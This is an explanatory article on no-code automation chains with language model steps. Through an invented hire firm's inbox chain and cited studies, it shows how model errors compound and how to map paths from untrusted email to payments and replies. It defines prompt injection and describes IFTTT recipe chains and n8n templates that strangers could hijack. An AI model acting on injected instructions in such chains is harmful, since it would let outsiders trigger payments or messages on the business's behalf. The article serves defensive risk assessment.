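# No-code automation chains with language model steps: how errors and attacks compound, and how to contain them

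## What a no-code chain is and where the language model sits in it

A no-code automation platform is an online service that lets people link the programs they use, such as an email account, a spreadsheet and a payment service, without writing code. The user picks an event in one program and the actions that should follow in others, and the platform carries out those actions each time the event happens. This automated sequence of steps is called a chain. Businesses use chains for routine office work, such as copying web form entries into a customer list or sending a reminder before an invoice falls due. For a long time, nearly every step followed a fixed rule. Many chains now also include a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes a reply to whatever text it receives. The chain then acts on the reply, sometimes before anyone has read it.

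### One message, from trigger to outside action

In an invented example, a firm of twelve people hires out building equipment and receives 600 messages a month in a shared inbox. Its chain has three steps that use a language model. Step A sorts each message by what the sender wants. Step B extracts the order number, the hire dates and the amount of money at issue. Step C writes a reply. The chain then sends the reply, updates the customer sheet (a spreadsheet of customer records) and, if the message calls for it, issues a credit of up to $100. Nobody at the firm looks at a message before the chain has dealt with it.

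Suppose a customer emails a firm to say they returned the generator on order 4471 two days early but were still charged $40 for each of those days. The arrival of this email is the trigger, the event that starts the chain. Zapier's *Learn key concepts in Zap workflows* also uses a new email as an example. Some triggers fire at once because the email program notifies the platform. For others, the platform checks for new emails at intervals, which on Zapier range from one to fifteen minutes depending on the firm's plan.

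Each step after the trigger takes data from earlier steps, does one job and passes on the result. The person who builds the chain decides which piece of data goes where, a task called mapping. Make's *Glossary* gives the example of a chain that copies the address and subject line of each incoming email into a spreadsheet. At the hire firm, the body of the email goes to all three model steps, and the order number that B returns goes to the step that updates the customer sheet. The mapping stays the same for every message, but the values change, and the later step uses whatever value it receives.

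Some steps only decide what the chain does next. A filter lets the chain continue only if a condition holds, and a set of paths sends different cases to different actions. The hire firm's $100 limit is a filter that compares the amount from step B with a number the owner typed in.

The chain needs access to each program it uses to read the inbox, edit the sheet and issue credits. A connection is the stored login or key that provides that access. Someone at the firm sets up each connection once, and the chain keeps using it, including at night and at weekends.

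The final steps are outside actions, which are steps with effects beyond the chain. Here they email the customer, change a row in the sheet, and send $80 from the firm's account. A run is one pass from the trigger to the last step, so 600 messages a month make 600 runs.

### The main platforms

Zapier is a hosted service with more than 10,000 apps in its catalogue, according to *Zapier AI*, the company's guide to its AI features (Spector, 2026). Make is also hosted, and shows a chain as a diagram in which data flows from one module to the next. n8n has a similar visual editor, but a business can run the software on its own servers for more control over its data. Users of Microsoft's Power Automate can start a chain from an event, a button or a schedule, and the chain's actions can span several services, including Teams and SharePoint.

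The platforms use different words for much the same things.

| Platform | Chain | Step | Plain model step | Agent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zapier | Zap | action | AI by Zapier | AI by Zapier with tools added |
| Make | scenario | module | a module from an AI app | Run an agent |
| n8n's *AI Agent* | workflow | node | nodes such as Text Classifier or LLM Chain | AI Agent |
| Microsoft's *Work with prompt actions* | flow | action | Run a Prompt | agent node, in Copilot Studio |

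Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building AI agents, and its agent node is recent. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) first listed the feature in July 2026 and showed it as launched by late October. n8n uses the word "chain" more narrowly. In n8n's *Agents vs chains*, it means a sequence of model calls without tools or memory, which would be only one part of a chain in the general sense.

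People don't have to place every step of a chain by hand. Power Automate's Copilot suggests actions based on a description in ordinary language. Spector explains that Zapier customers can tell an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT what the chain should do, and the assistant builds it, adding model steps where it finds that the work needs judgment. A business can therefore have model steps in its chain that nobody there deliberately chose.

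### Sorting, writing and choosing tools

Language models do many different tasks inside these chains. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, identifying the model's main task in each of 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. The main task was writing text in 31% of the workflows, extracting information in 18%, planning and acting with tools in 17%, and sorting into categories in 10%. Another language model assigned these labels, which matched the researchers' own in 192 of 200 cases. The sample consists of templates that people chose to share, many of them probably demonstrations, so the percentages describe the examples builders copy from more than the workflows businesses run.

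A step that sorts or extracts has the narrowest output. Step A returns one label from a short list, and step B returns a few fields. On Zapier the builder names each field, gives it a type and can mark it as required. Later steps can easily use this output, and it is fairly easy to test because a fixed rule can check whether a label is on the list or an amount is a number. The damage from a mistake depends on what the label or number controls. If A marks a complaint as a booking, the customer gets an odd reply. If B reads $80 as $8, or finds an amount in a message that asked for no money, the mistake reaches the firm's accounts.

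A step that writes text can go wrong in many more ways. Step C might quote last year's prices, admit fault for an injury or promise a delivery on a public holiday, and there is no list of permitted answers to check its reply against. But the builder still controls where the text goes. One n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe sorts incoming Gmail messages, writes a suitable answer to each and saves it as a draft in the original conversation. A person then decides whether to send it. If the last action were different, the same chain would send its answers directly. Microsoft's *Use your prompt in Power Automate* first gives a basic example that posts the model's text straight into a Teams chat, then presents human review as an optional addition. Tang and colleagues detected a human decision before an outside action in under 3% of the n8n templates.

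In an agent step, the model also chooses which actions to take, in what order and how often. The builder writes instructions and connects a set of tools, each of which is an action in some app. According to n8n's *What agents do*, the agent may run once to set itself up, again to call a tool, and again to evaluate what the tool returned before it answers. The builder can also leave the details of each action to the model. For each field of a tool, Zapier lets the builder set a fixed value, have the model pick from a list, have the model write the value, or hide the field.

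The hire firm could replace steps A, B and C with one agent step that has tools to look up orders, send email, edit the customer sheet and issue credits. The agent might handle the generator customer's message just as the old chain did, or perhaps better, since it could first look up order 4471 and confirm the return date. It could also issue the credit twice or edit an unrelated row. The $100 filter would no longer help, because a filter sits between steps and the agent would issue credits inside a single step. The owner would have to build the limit into the credit tool or the payment service. Zapier can pause a run for approval before the model uses a particular tool, but the builder has to switch this on for each tool. Zapier also limits how much one agent step can do in a run, by default to 75 tasks (Zapier's unit of usage). When the step reaches that limit, Zapier pauses the run and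 asks a person whether to continue.

Microsoft describes a more limited role for the agent. In its example, the agent node reads a support ticket, looks up the customer's history and drafts a response, while the surrounding workflow controls the overall sequence. Microsoft says that control then returns to the workflow and execution "continues predictably". This limits what the agent can set in motion, but it offers less protection against a bad answer, because the fixed steps that follow will carry out a wrong decision too.

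The three uses differ in how much the builder decides in advance. In a sorting step, the builder fixes the possible answers and the actions that follow from them. In a writing step, the builder fixes only the actions, and in an agent step perhaps only the list of tools. This difference alone doesn't determine how dangerous a step is, because an agent whose only tool looks up opening hours can do less harm than a sorting step whose label releases a payment.

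The platforms' advice on where to use agents is inconsistent. Make recommends an agent for work that needs flexible reasoning, an ordinary AI module for work such as translating or summarising, and no AI for syncing data or processing orders. Because AI results are unpredictable, it tells customers to choose tasks they would trust an intern with, and to avoid sensitive data and high-stakes financial decisions. Yet one of its suggested agents screens job candidates, which involves personal data and a process that many countries regulate closely. Make also suggests an agent for categorising support tickets, although Zapier offers ready-made prompts for that job in its plain model step, and the hire firm's step A does it without tools.

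### A wrong answer in the right format

Fixed steps make mistakes too. A rule that sent every message containing the word "refund" to the credit step would wrongly include a customer who writes that she does not want a refund. But it would make the same mistake with that sentence every time, and anyone who opened the chain could read the rule and see why. Make's test for a chain without AI is that it always gives the same output for a given input. Microsoft's training material calls the agent node "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can lead to different results. Zapier encourages its customers to keep model steps to a minimum and offers to replace an AI step with a fixed one if it does the same thing on every run. By the company's own figures, AI makes up only 18% of steps among its leading adopters. A low share doesn't guarantee low risk, since one model step near the start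 of a chain can supply the values for everything after it.

Businesses accept the uncertainty because customers write in their own words, which fixed rules handle poorly. Suppose the customer with the generator had written, "We've got 4417 on site at the moment, but it was 4471 that went back early." Step B returns order number 4417 instead of 4471, and an amount of $80. Both fields have the right type. Order 4417 exists and belongs to the same customer, so the sheet updates. The amount is under $100, so the filter passes it. Step C receives the order number from B along with the email and writes a reply confirming a credit on order 4417, which the chain sends.

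No step has failed in a way the platform can detect. Tang and colleagues also note that a model step can execute successfully and still produce wrong content, as when an invoice chain writes an incomplete amount into a database. Zapier counts a task whenever an action completes, even if that action issues a credit on the wrong order. A silent failure is a run that the platform reports as successful although its result is wrong. This one is harder to notice than most because the email, the sheet and the credit all match. The firm will probably learn of it from the customer, if the customer reads the reply closely.

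### Errors that travel and strangers who write in

An error compounds when later steps use an earlier step's wrong output as if it were correct, as happened with order 4417 in the reply, the sheet and the credit. A stranger's influence also compounds, because someone who can steer one model step can use every connection and outside action that the step's output can reach.

Anyone with an email address can write to the hire firm's inbox, so all 600 messages a month are untrusted input, meaning text that someone outside the business can write and that reaches the chain. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. Adversa AI's *Zapier Agent Security Risks*, a security company's profile of the platform, points out that Zapier's default configuration combines text from outside, stored logins to private data, and ways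 of sending data out, and that its chains act without asking for approval of each action. The company bases its risk scores on its own method, so they deserve some caution. The combination is easy to confirm at the hire firm, whose chain needs all three elements to answer a customer's email about an order.

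## Mapping every path from outside text to an outside action

The owner of the hire firm can map the chain to work out what a stranger's email could set off. Each path on the map runs from the point where an outsider's words enter, through the steps that use those words or values taken from them, to an outside action. One email usually starts several paths, because the platform passes the same text to several steps. A plain list of steps isn't enough for most chains. Fewer than a quarter of the n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues studied ran in a straight line, and most of the others branched, looped or had several separate parts.

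### Listing what goes in and what comes out

The owner begins by listing the places where an outsider's text enters. It helps to ask who could have written the text, regardless of which program now holds it. In an email, the subject line, the sender's name and any attachments come from the sender, as does the body. Outsiders' text can also sit in the firm's own data. If a chain copies customers' remarks into a notes column in the customer sheet, any chain that later reads that column takes in strangers' text, even though only staff can open the sheet. The list also includes web forms, calendar invitations, file names and any web page that an agent step looks up, since outsiders may have written their contents.

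The owner next notes which text goes into each model step, which fields come out and where each field goes. Step B's order number, for instance, goes to both the customer sheet and step C. The owner has to open each step to find this out, because names are a poor guide. When Tang and colleagues tried to identify the model's task from keywords in names and prompts, the result matched their own judgement in only 81 of 200 workflows. Words such as "extract" and "process" appear in descriptions of every sort of work. A model step can also be a generic web request whose name doesn't suggest a language model.

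The list of outside actions covers everything that sends, changes, deletes or pays. For each action, the owner should trace where the value in every field comes from. Step C writes the hire firm's replies, but the recipient's address comes straight from the incoming email, so the sender picks the recipient without any model involved. If the chain has an agent step, each of its tools counts as a separate outside action, even one the model is instructed to use rarely.

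The easiest paths to miss are those where one chain's results start another chain. On Zapier, an action in one chain can trigger another chain or even restart its own. A chain that answers every new email will answer its own replies if its trigger also searches the Sent folder. Zapier advises customers to limit the search to the inbox and to use a trigger that fires only for new conversations. A loop like this attracts attention because it quickly uses up the tasks in the firm's plan, but a one-way link between two chains can go unnoticed for much longer.

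*SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes such a link on IFTTT, a service that connects apps and household devices through if-then rules called recipes. One public recipe let almost anyone create an event in the owner's calendar by sending an email. Another created a recurring payment whenever a new calendar event matched a certain format. Each recipe looked harmless by itself, but someone who sent a suitably worded email could collect payments from anyone who used both.

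Suppose the hire firm has an older chain that watches the customer sheet and texts a driver to collect the equipment whenever a hire's end date changes. Step B supplies hire dates as well as order numbers. If B confuses order 4471 with order 4417, the sheet shows the wrong hire as finished, and the driver goes to collect a machine that the customer is still using. The owner can't see the older chain in the editor for the inbox chain, so the path seems to end at the spreadsheet.

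Some platforms can do part of this work. Make offers Make Grid, an automatically generated map of a customer's scenarios, apps, data stores and AI components that updates every two minutes. According to Make, clicking on a shared table shows which scenarios read from it and which write to it, and a search also covers the instructions inside AI agents. In late November, n8n (2026) added a settings page that lists every installed type of node and credential, with the number of workflows that use each. The page helps with the inventory but doesn't show paths. An n8n template charts which workflows run which others, but it looks only for direct calls, so it would probably miss a link that depends on a changed row in a spreadsheet. A map made from one platform's data also leaves out chains on other platforms and forwarding rules in the email program, which the owner has to add by hand.

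### Marking and rating the paths

The owner then marks each path by what stands between the model's output and the action, using three categories from Tang and colleagues. A path is direct if the output goes straight to the action. It passes through logic if at least one step in between branches, filters, parses or checks, as in an invoice template that looks for duplicates before it updates a database. It passes through a person if someone has to approve the action first, as in a template that holds a post until someone accepts it in Slack or by email.

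At the hire firm, the map has four outside actions, including the text message from the older chain.

| Outside action | Path from the customer's email | Mark | Who sees it | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | email → step C → send (C also uses B's order number) | direct | the customer | No. It can only send a correction |
| Change to the customer sheet | email → step B → row | direct | staff | Yes, if someone still has the old value |
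| Credit of up to $100 | email → steps A and B → branch on A's label → $100 filter → payment | logic | the customer and whoever does the accounts | Partly. The customer may have to agree |
| Text to the driver | email → step B → row → older chain → text | direct | the driver, then the customer | Only until the driver arrives |

No path passes through a person. Only the credit has logic before it, a branch and a $100 filter, and neither compares the amount with the order. The mark "logic" therefore means only that a rule comes before the action, and the owner still has to read the rule to see what it tests.

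An action can have several paths with different marks. If the firm required approval for replies to complaints but not for replies about bookings, the reply action would have one path through a person and one without. The owner should then rate the action by its least protected path, because a wrong value can get through there even if the other paths are well protected.

The last two columns help the owner decide where to start. The reply goes out on all 600 runs a month, the customer can read it immediately, and the firm can't take it back. A mistaken credit may cost more than a clumsy reply, but the $100 limit caps the loss on each run, and only some messages call for a credit. Only staff see the change to the sheet, and they can usually correct it, but it shouldn't be rated the safest action because the older chain acts on the new date before anyone has had a chance to fix it.

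### How public n8n workflows connect models to actions

Tang and colleagues collected their 6,003 workflows from public n8n templates, keeping those with at least one language model component and at least two working steps, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates. Besides writing, extracting, planning with tools and sorting, the models' main tasks included answering questions (8.5% of the workflows), summarising text (7.0%) and analysing data (6.7%). Code, translation and content moderation together made up less than 2.1%, so hardly any of these workflows used a model mainly to screen text.

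n8n stores each workflow as a file that records its steps, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers wrote a program that started at every model step and followed the connections forward for up to six steps. The program noted whether it reached an outside action, such as an email, a chat message or a database entry, and what it passed on the way. It then gave each workflow a single label.

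| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside action reached through logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Outside action reached directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Outside action reached through a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

The researchers inspected 200 workflows by hand and confirmed that the program had captured the structure of their paths correctly. The program gives each workflow a single label, in order of priority. If any path passes through a person, the workflow counts as having a person in the path, even if its other paths do not. If no path passes through a person but at least one passes through logic, the workflow counts as logic. It counts as direct only if the program found neither.

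Leaving aside the older chain, the hire firm's inbox chain would be counted in the logic group because of the $100 filter, even though its replies go out directly. If the owner added an approval step for credits alone, the chain would move to the group with a person in the path, but the replies would still go out unread. So, as far as the program could trace the paths, between 26.52% and 71.1% of workflows have a direct path. The upper figure is the share of workflows in which it found any path to an outside action. The share with a person in every path is at most 2.78% by this count, and may be much lower.

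"Logic" is also a broad category. It includes Switch nodes that route a message according to the model's own label, and parsers that check only the output's format. In the study's general list of node types, the logic group also includes Edit Fields, Merge and Wait, which rearrange data, join branches and pause the run. A model's output can pass through all of these without any step checking whether it is true. Logic steps are common around models for reasons such as preparing the input and tidying the result. The most common arrangement in the sample, at 27% of the places where a model appeared, had a logic step on each side.

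The program may have missed some human control. It looked for approval steps and explicit phrases such as "wait for approval", and ignored vague words like "review" that might describe the task itself. A workflow that saves its replies as Gmail drafts has no approval step, yet a person decides whether each reply goes out. The program may also have missed some outside actions. In n8n, tools attach to an agent through a separate kind of connection. Tang and colleagues counted 3,435 of these connections and kept them apart from the ordinary flow between steps. A workflow whose agent sends email through an attached tool may therefore show no path to an outside action, and this could be true of some of the 1,363 workflows in that group.

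The files also contain no record of actual runs, so the figures describe how people designed these workflows, not how often they went wrong. Private chains could be better protected than shared templates, since someone sharing a template may leave out approvals to keep the example short, and a business that handles real money has more reason to include them. But they could also be worse protected if a business copies a template as it is and connects more actions to it later.

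### What the error-handling counts measure

Tang and colleagues also counted the workflows with features that determine what n8n does when a step fails. A step can try again, carry on despite the error, or pass on output even when it has no data. Separate nodes can stop the run or start an error workflow. Of the 6,003 workflows, 1,829 (30%) had at least one of these features.

Many such settings have nothing to do with a language model, such as one that retries a step when a spreadsheet is unavailable. The researchers therefore traced back from each setting until they reached a model step, a tool or another error handler, and treated the setting as tied to a model's output only if they reached a model step first. That left 684 workflows, or 11% of the total. This strict method may have excluded some relevant cases. Most of the error handling in the full sample was light, with 2,608 settings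 for continuing or rerouting after an error and 1,854 for retrying, but only 111 nodes that stop the run and 100 that start an error workflow.

Even the 684 workflows have little protection against a wrong answer in the right format. Step B did not fail when it returned order 4417, so it would not have triggered a retry or an error workflow. A setting that lets the run continue can make things worse, because later steps then work with a missing or incomplete value. The count also leaves out ordinary IF nodes, so a workflow that compares every amount with the order record could appear to have no error handling. The 11% is best read as the share of workflows whose builders prepared for a model step that breaks or returns something the next step can't use.

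### Earlier work on IFTTT recipes

*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) traced similar paths in 19,323 public IFTTT recipes, before language models became common in office automation chains. The researchers labelled each trigger and action by who could cause it and who could know about it. They counted a recipe as potentially unsafe if a less trusted source could control a more trusted action, or if private information could reach a wider audience. This applied to 49.9% of the recipes. The figure fell to 37.0% when they left out recipes whose safety depended on the user's circumstances, such as whether a cloud folder was shared or private.

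About a third of all the recipes had the first problem, control by a less trusted source. The most frequent case was usually benign, because the source was a well-known website such as that of the *New York Times*. The researchers reviewed 200 of the flagged recipes by hand and judged a little more than a third unlikely to cause harm. They also simulated individual users' accounts and found that someone with 30 recipes would have, on average, at least one pair in which one recipe set off the other. IFTTT gave users no way to see this.

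*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020), a later study by several of the same researchers, examined 743 rules that 28 users had installed in their own accounts. An updated version of the automatic method flagged 57% of them. After considering each rule's title, what its action could do and, for some rules, what the user had told them about it, the researchers concluded that just over 3% of the rules could cause harm by leaking information and that 8.6% carried a serious risk from outside control. Much of the difference came from the action at the end of the path, since 64% of the rules flagged for outside control only wrote to a log or notified the user.

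That result is a good reason to rate the actions as well as count the paths. Many paths on the map will turn out to be harmless or hard to exploit. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found eight hijackable templates among 9,154 on n8n. The low figures for home users are less reassuring for an office inbox, because Cobb and colleagues recruited participants mainly from home-automation forums, and incoming messages triggered only 19 of the 743 rules. At the hire firm, an incoming message triggers every run, and the chain can answer it with a promise or a payment.

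## Estimating how often a chain will act on a wrong output

The hire firm's map shows where a wrong value can travel, but not how often one will. The owner needs to know both, because fifty wrong replies a month call for more protection than five. To make a rough estimate, the owner needs the share of messages on which each model step gives the right output. Suppose the owner has compared a sample of outputs with the original emails and found that step A picks the right label for 97% of messages, step B extracts every field correctly for 95%, and step C writes an acceptable reply for 98%.

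### Multiplying the steps' accuracies

Out of 600 messages a month, step A labels 582 correctly. Step B is right on 95% of those, which leaves about 553, and step C is right on 98% of those, which leaves about 542. The chain therefore gets everything right on about 90% of its runs (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.903) and makes at least one mistake on about 58 messages a month. Step B, the least accurate step, is wrong on only about 30, so an owner who judged the chain by its worst step would expect about half the actual number of runs with mistakes.

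For a chain of n steps, the chance that a run contains no mistake is R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the accuracy of one step. The owner can also estimate the chance of at least one mistake by adding up the error rates. Here 3% + 5% + 2% makes 10%, or 60 runs. The sum is never too low, and it is close to 1 − R when the error rates are small. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems of AI agents, proves a version of this limit. If n subtasks each have the same independent chance of error, the chance that the whole job fails is at most n times that chance.

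The same formula gives the number of steps a chain can have before flawless runs become too rare. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit as ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy of every step and s is the lowest acceptable chance of a flawless run. That chance drops below one half at the 14th step if steps are 95% accurate and at the 69th if they are 99% accurate, so a small improvement in each step allows a much longer chain. But a business that wants 95% of runs to be flawless can have only five steps, even if each is 99% accurate.

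Removing a model step takes one factor out of the product. *Reducing Error Compounding in GenAI Systems* (Guglielmone Nemi, 2026) gives an example with made-up figures. Four model steps at 95% each produce a correct result about 81% of the time, and replacing two of them with fixed steps at 98% and 97% raises this to about 87%. Part of that gain comes from raising one of the remaining model steps from 95% to 96%, without which the result is about 86%. If the hire firm's customers correctly chose their reason for writing from a list on a web form, the chain would no longer need step A, and the number of runs with a mistake would fall from 58 to 41.

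### Where the product goes wrong

The multiplication is always correct if the second number is B's accuracy on the messages that A got right, and the third is C's accuracy on the messages that both A and B got right. An owner who measures each step separately doesn't have those numbers, and can safely use the separate figures instead only if a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another.

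In practice, mistakes often share a cause. A rambling email with two order numbers and a half-withdrawn complaint is hard for all three steps. If A and C made mistakes only on messages that B also got wrong, only 30 runs a month would contain a mistake. If no two steps ever failed on the same message, there would be 60. The estimate of 58 is therefore close to the worst case, and shared causes usually bring the count down. They also make the runs that do contain mistakes worse, because several outputs are wrong at once and may agree with each other, as the reply, the sheet and the credit did for order 4417. If all three steps use the same model, a change to that model could lower all three accuracies on the same day, and an average taken over earlier months would not reflect the drop.

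A later step can also correct an earlier one, but the correction helps only the actions that come after it. Step C receives the whole email along with B's order number, so it may detect a mismatch. On the firm's map, the reply depends on B and C, so 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 of replies are right and about 41 a month are wrong. If C corrects a third of B's mistakes, wrong replies fall to about 32 a month. But the sheet and the credit take B's value directly, so 58 runs still contain a mistake somewhere. In the generator case, the customer would read that the credit is for order 4471 while the firm's records show 4417.

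Some mistakes have no effect on any action. Step B might find an amount in a message that asks for no money, but if A has labelled the message as a booking, the chain never reaches the credit step. If a third of B's mistakes are of this kind, its harmful error rate is 3.3% and the number of harmful runs drops from 58 to 49. These lower figures hold only while the chain stays the same. If someone later adds a step that copies the amount into a monthly report, the same mistakes will put wrong amounts in the report.

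The chain may also handle one kind of message very badly without the average showing it. For example, one message in ten might mention two or more orders.

| | Ordinary messages | Messages with several orders |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 540 | 60 |
| Step A correct | 98.9% | 80% |
| Step B correct | 98.3% | 65% |
| Step C correct | 98.9% | 90% |
| Runs with a mistake | 21 | 32 |

Across all 600 messages, the three steps' accuracy still averages 97%, 95% and 98%, and the total of 53 bad runs is slightly lower than the first estimate. But more than half of the customers with several orders get a bad run, and these are probably the firm's larger customers.

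*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of this size when language models wrote longer answers to questions on ten subjects. Factual accuracy averaged 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ranged from 0.589 for black holes to 0.906 for photosynthesis. These figures don't transfer to an office inbox, which has different subjects, but the owner should still estimate accuracy separately for any unusual type of message where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a report of an injury.

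### What happens to a mistake at each handover

The product formula gives the chance that a mistake occurs, but it doesn't cover what later steps do with the mistake. Most of the evidence on that comes from research systems in which several language model agents pass text to one another.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a sequence of four agents that answered financial questions. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer looked for inconsistencies. Each agent saw only the text from the agent before it. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after the researcher finished, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

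They describe four states that a wrong figure can pass through: a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative, and finally an error that nobody can see. In their example, a company's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase, the writer explains it with supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the explanation. At each of the three handovers, a simple program compared the text with the correct figures. It missed the altered figures 24.6% of the time at the first handover, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

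These percentages measure how often an error gets past a program that has the right answers, not how often a model makes an error or passes one on. When Singh and Pawar ran the sequence with no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. The others had dropped out along the way, although some may still have affected numbers calculated from them. With a check at every handover, 16.2% remained.

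The experiment also tests the product formula, which predicts too few surviving errors. Multiplying the three escape rates gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, but 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that changed format, for example from "$71.2 billion" to "71.2B", which the program failed to match. A figure in an awkward format could probably get past all three checks for the same reason, so the misses were not independent. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught only 76.9%, leaving 23.1% uncaught, more than twice what the product predicts.

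The study is most relevant to the hire firm's reply, which puts step B's order number into a confident sentence about a credit. The number is harder to check there than in the sheet, where it appears unchanged and anyone can still compare it with the email. The firm's chain also passes separate fields between steps, which may keep errors easier to find, but Singh and Pawar didn't test that arrangement. Because they inserted every error themselves, the owner can't use their results to estimate how often step B will make one.

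Jamshidi and colleagues found that later models in a sequence mostly reduced errors. In 500 runs, two or three models answered the same question in turn, each building on the answers before it. In the three-model sequences, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the individual false claims the researchers tracked, the next model corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted most of the rest. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three answers, partly because the later models also removed or diluted true statements.

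Some of that improvement comes from the choice of models. The average score for each position in the sequence is identical to the average for one model, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, which put the models with lower scores later. Tests of other orders give a fairer comparison. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. Building on earlier answers therefore did seem to help, but by less than the headline figures imply.

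The two studies probably disagree because their later models saw different information. In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment, every model received the original question and all the earlier answers. Singh and Pawar's agents received only the previous agent's text, so the analyst could not discover that the costs were wrong. The hire firm's chain contains both arrangements. Step C can compare B's order number with the email, while the steps that edit the sheet and issue the credit have only B's fields and act on them. Passing the original message to later model steps gives them a chance to correct mistakes, but it also lets a stranger's text influence those steps directly.

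Another way to study handovers is to measure how much of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier steps. In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) divide the uncertainty of each decision into two parts. One part remains even when all the earlier decisions are fixed, and it appears as variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. The other part is inherited, meaning that the decision would have been different if an earlier one had been. Mathematically, the first part is the entropy of the current decision given the earlier ones, and the second is the sum of the current decision's mutual information with each earlier one. The researchers estimated both by running each task ten times and sampling ten possible decisions at every step.

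In tests of five models on operating-system tasks and on questions that required several searches, most of the uncertainty in the first few steps usually came from the step itself. In later steps, most of it was inherited from earlier ones. This suggests that when a late step gives unstable results, its own instructions may be fine, and the place for the owner to look is earlier in the chain.

Uncertainty is only a modest guide to error, however. On the operating-system tasks, the combined measure rated a failed attempt as more uncertain than a successful one about 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the best existing measure. For the multi-search questions, the figures were 63% and 59%. A model can also be certain and wrong. If step B wrongly returned order 4417 every time it read the generator customer's email, repeated sampling would show no uncertainty.

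### The dispute over exponential growth

The product formula implies that reliability falls exponentially as a chain gets longer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made this argument about language models in general, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if each token has a chance e of being wrong, an output of T tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. At a 1% error rate, this probability halves about every 70 tokens, roughly the length of a short email.

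Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error. The alternative is a process that moves between two states, right and wrong, with some chance of returning from wrong to right. Miranda proposes comparing both descriptions with data from real systems, especially those with a checker that lets the model try again, but doesn't report any results.

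Whether later steps repair errors matters more in longer chains. As an invented example, suppose each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error. If no step ever corrects an error, 14% of runs are wrong after three steps and 64% after twenty. If each step also has a 30% chance of repairing an error it receives, about 10% of runs are wrong after three steps, and the share levels off at about 14% however many steps follow. The two sides of the dispute therefore predict nearly the same error rate for a chain as short as the hire firm's, but their predictions are much further apart for an agent step that makes dozens of decisions in a single run.

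Sinha and colleagues tested long sequences and found that, for some models, the chance of a flawless run fell faster than exponentially. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model looked up one word and added its number to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet for the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

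To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of mistakes in the record rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its input contains its own earlier ones. Larger models performed better with a long record but were still prone to self-conditioning.

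The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning models could also carry out far more additions in a single turn. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. For models that answered directly, removing the record of earlier turns reduced the effect.

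The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave the same Qwen3 models an even simpler job, adding one to a counter at every turn, and they did this reliably where they had failed to keep a running total. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested more recent models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event physically causes the next. Two of the systems tested, one using Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra, scored about a fifth as much on scenes with 13 stages as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model also affects how well it handles longer tasks. Three-dimensional modelling has little in common with answering customers, so the result mainly shows that length remains a problem.

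A chain with separate model steps avoids part of the danger that Sinha and colleagues describe, because steps A, B and C are separate calls to a model and none of them receives a long record of its own past answers. An agent step does receive one, because it processes the results of its earlier actions before choosing the next. If the hire firm replaced its three steps with an agent, a reasoning model would be the safer choice, and the owner could infer less about the whole run from the accuracy of a single decision.

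### Error amplification in groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure for compounding. It compares single agents with four ways of organising a group, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. By its measure, errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them, and 4.4 times when a coordinator reviewed the agents' work.

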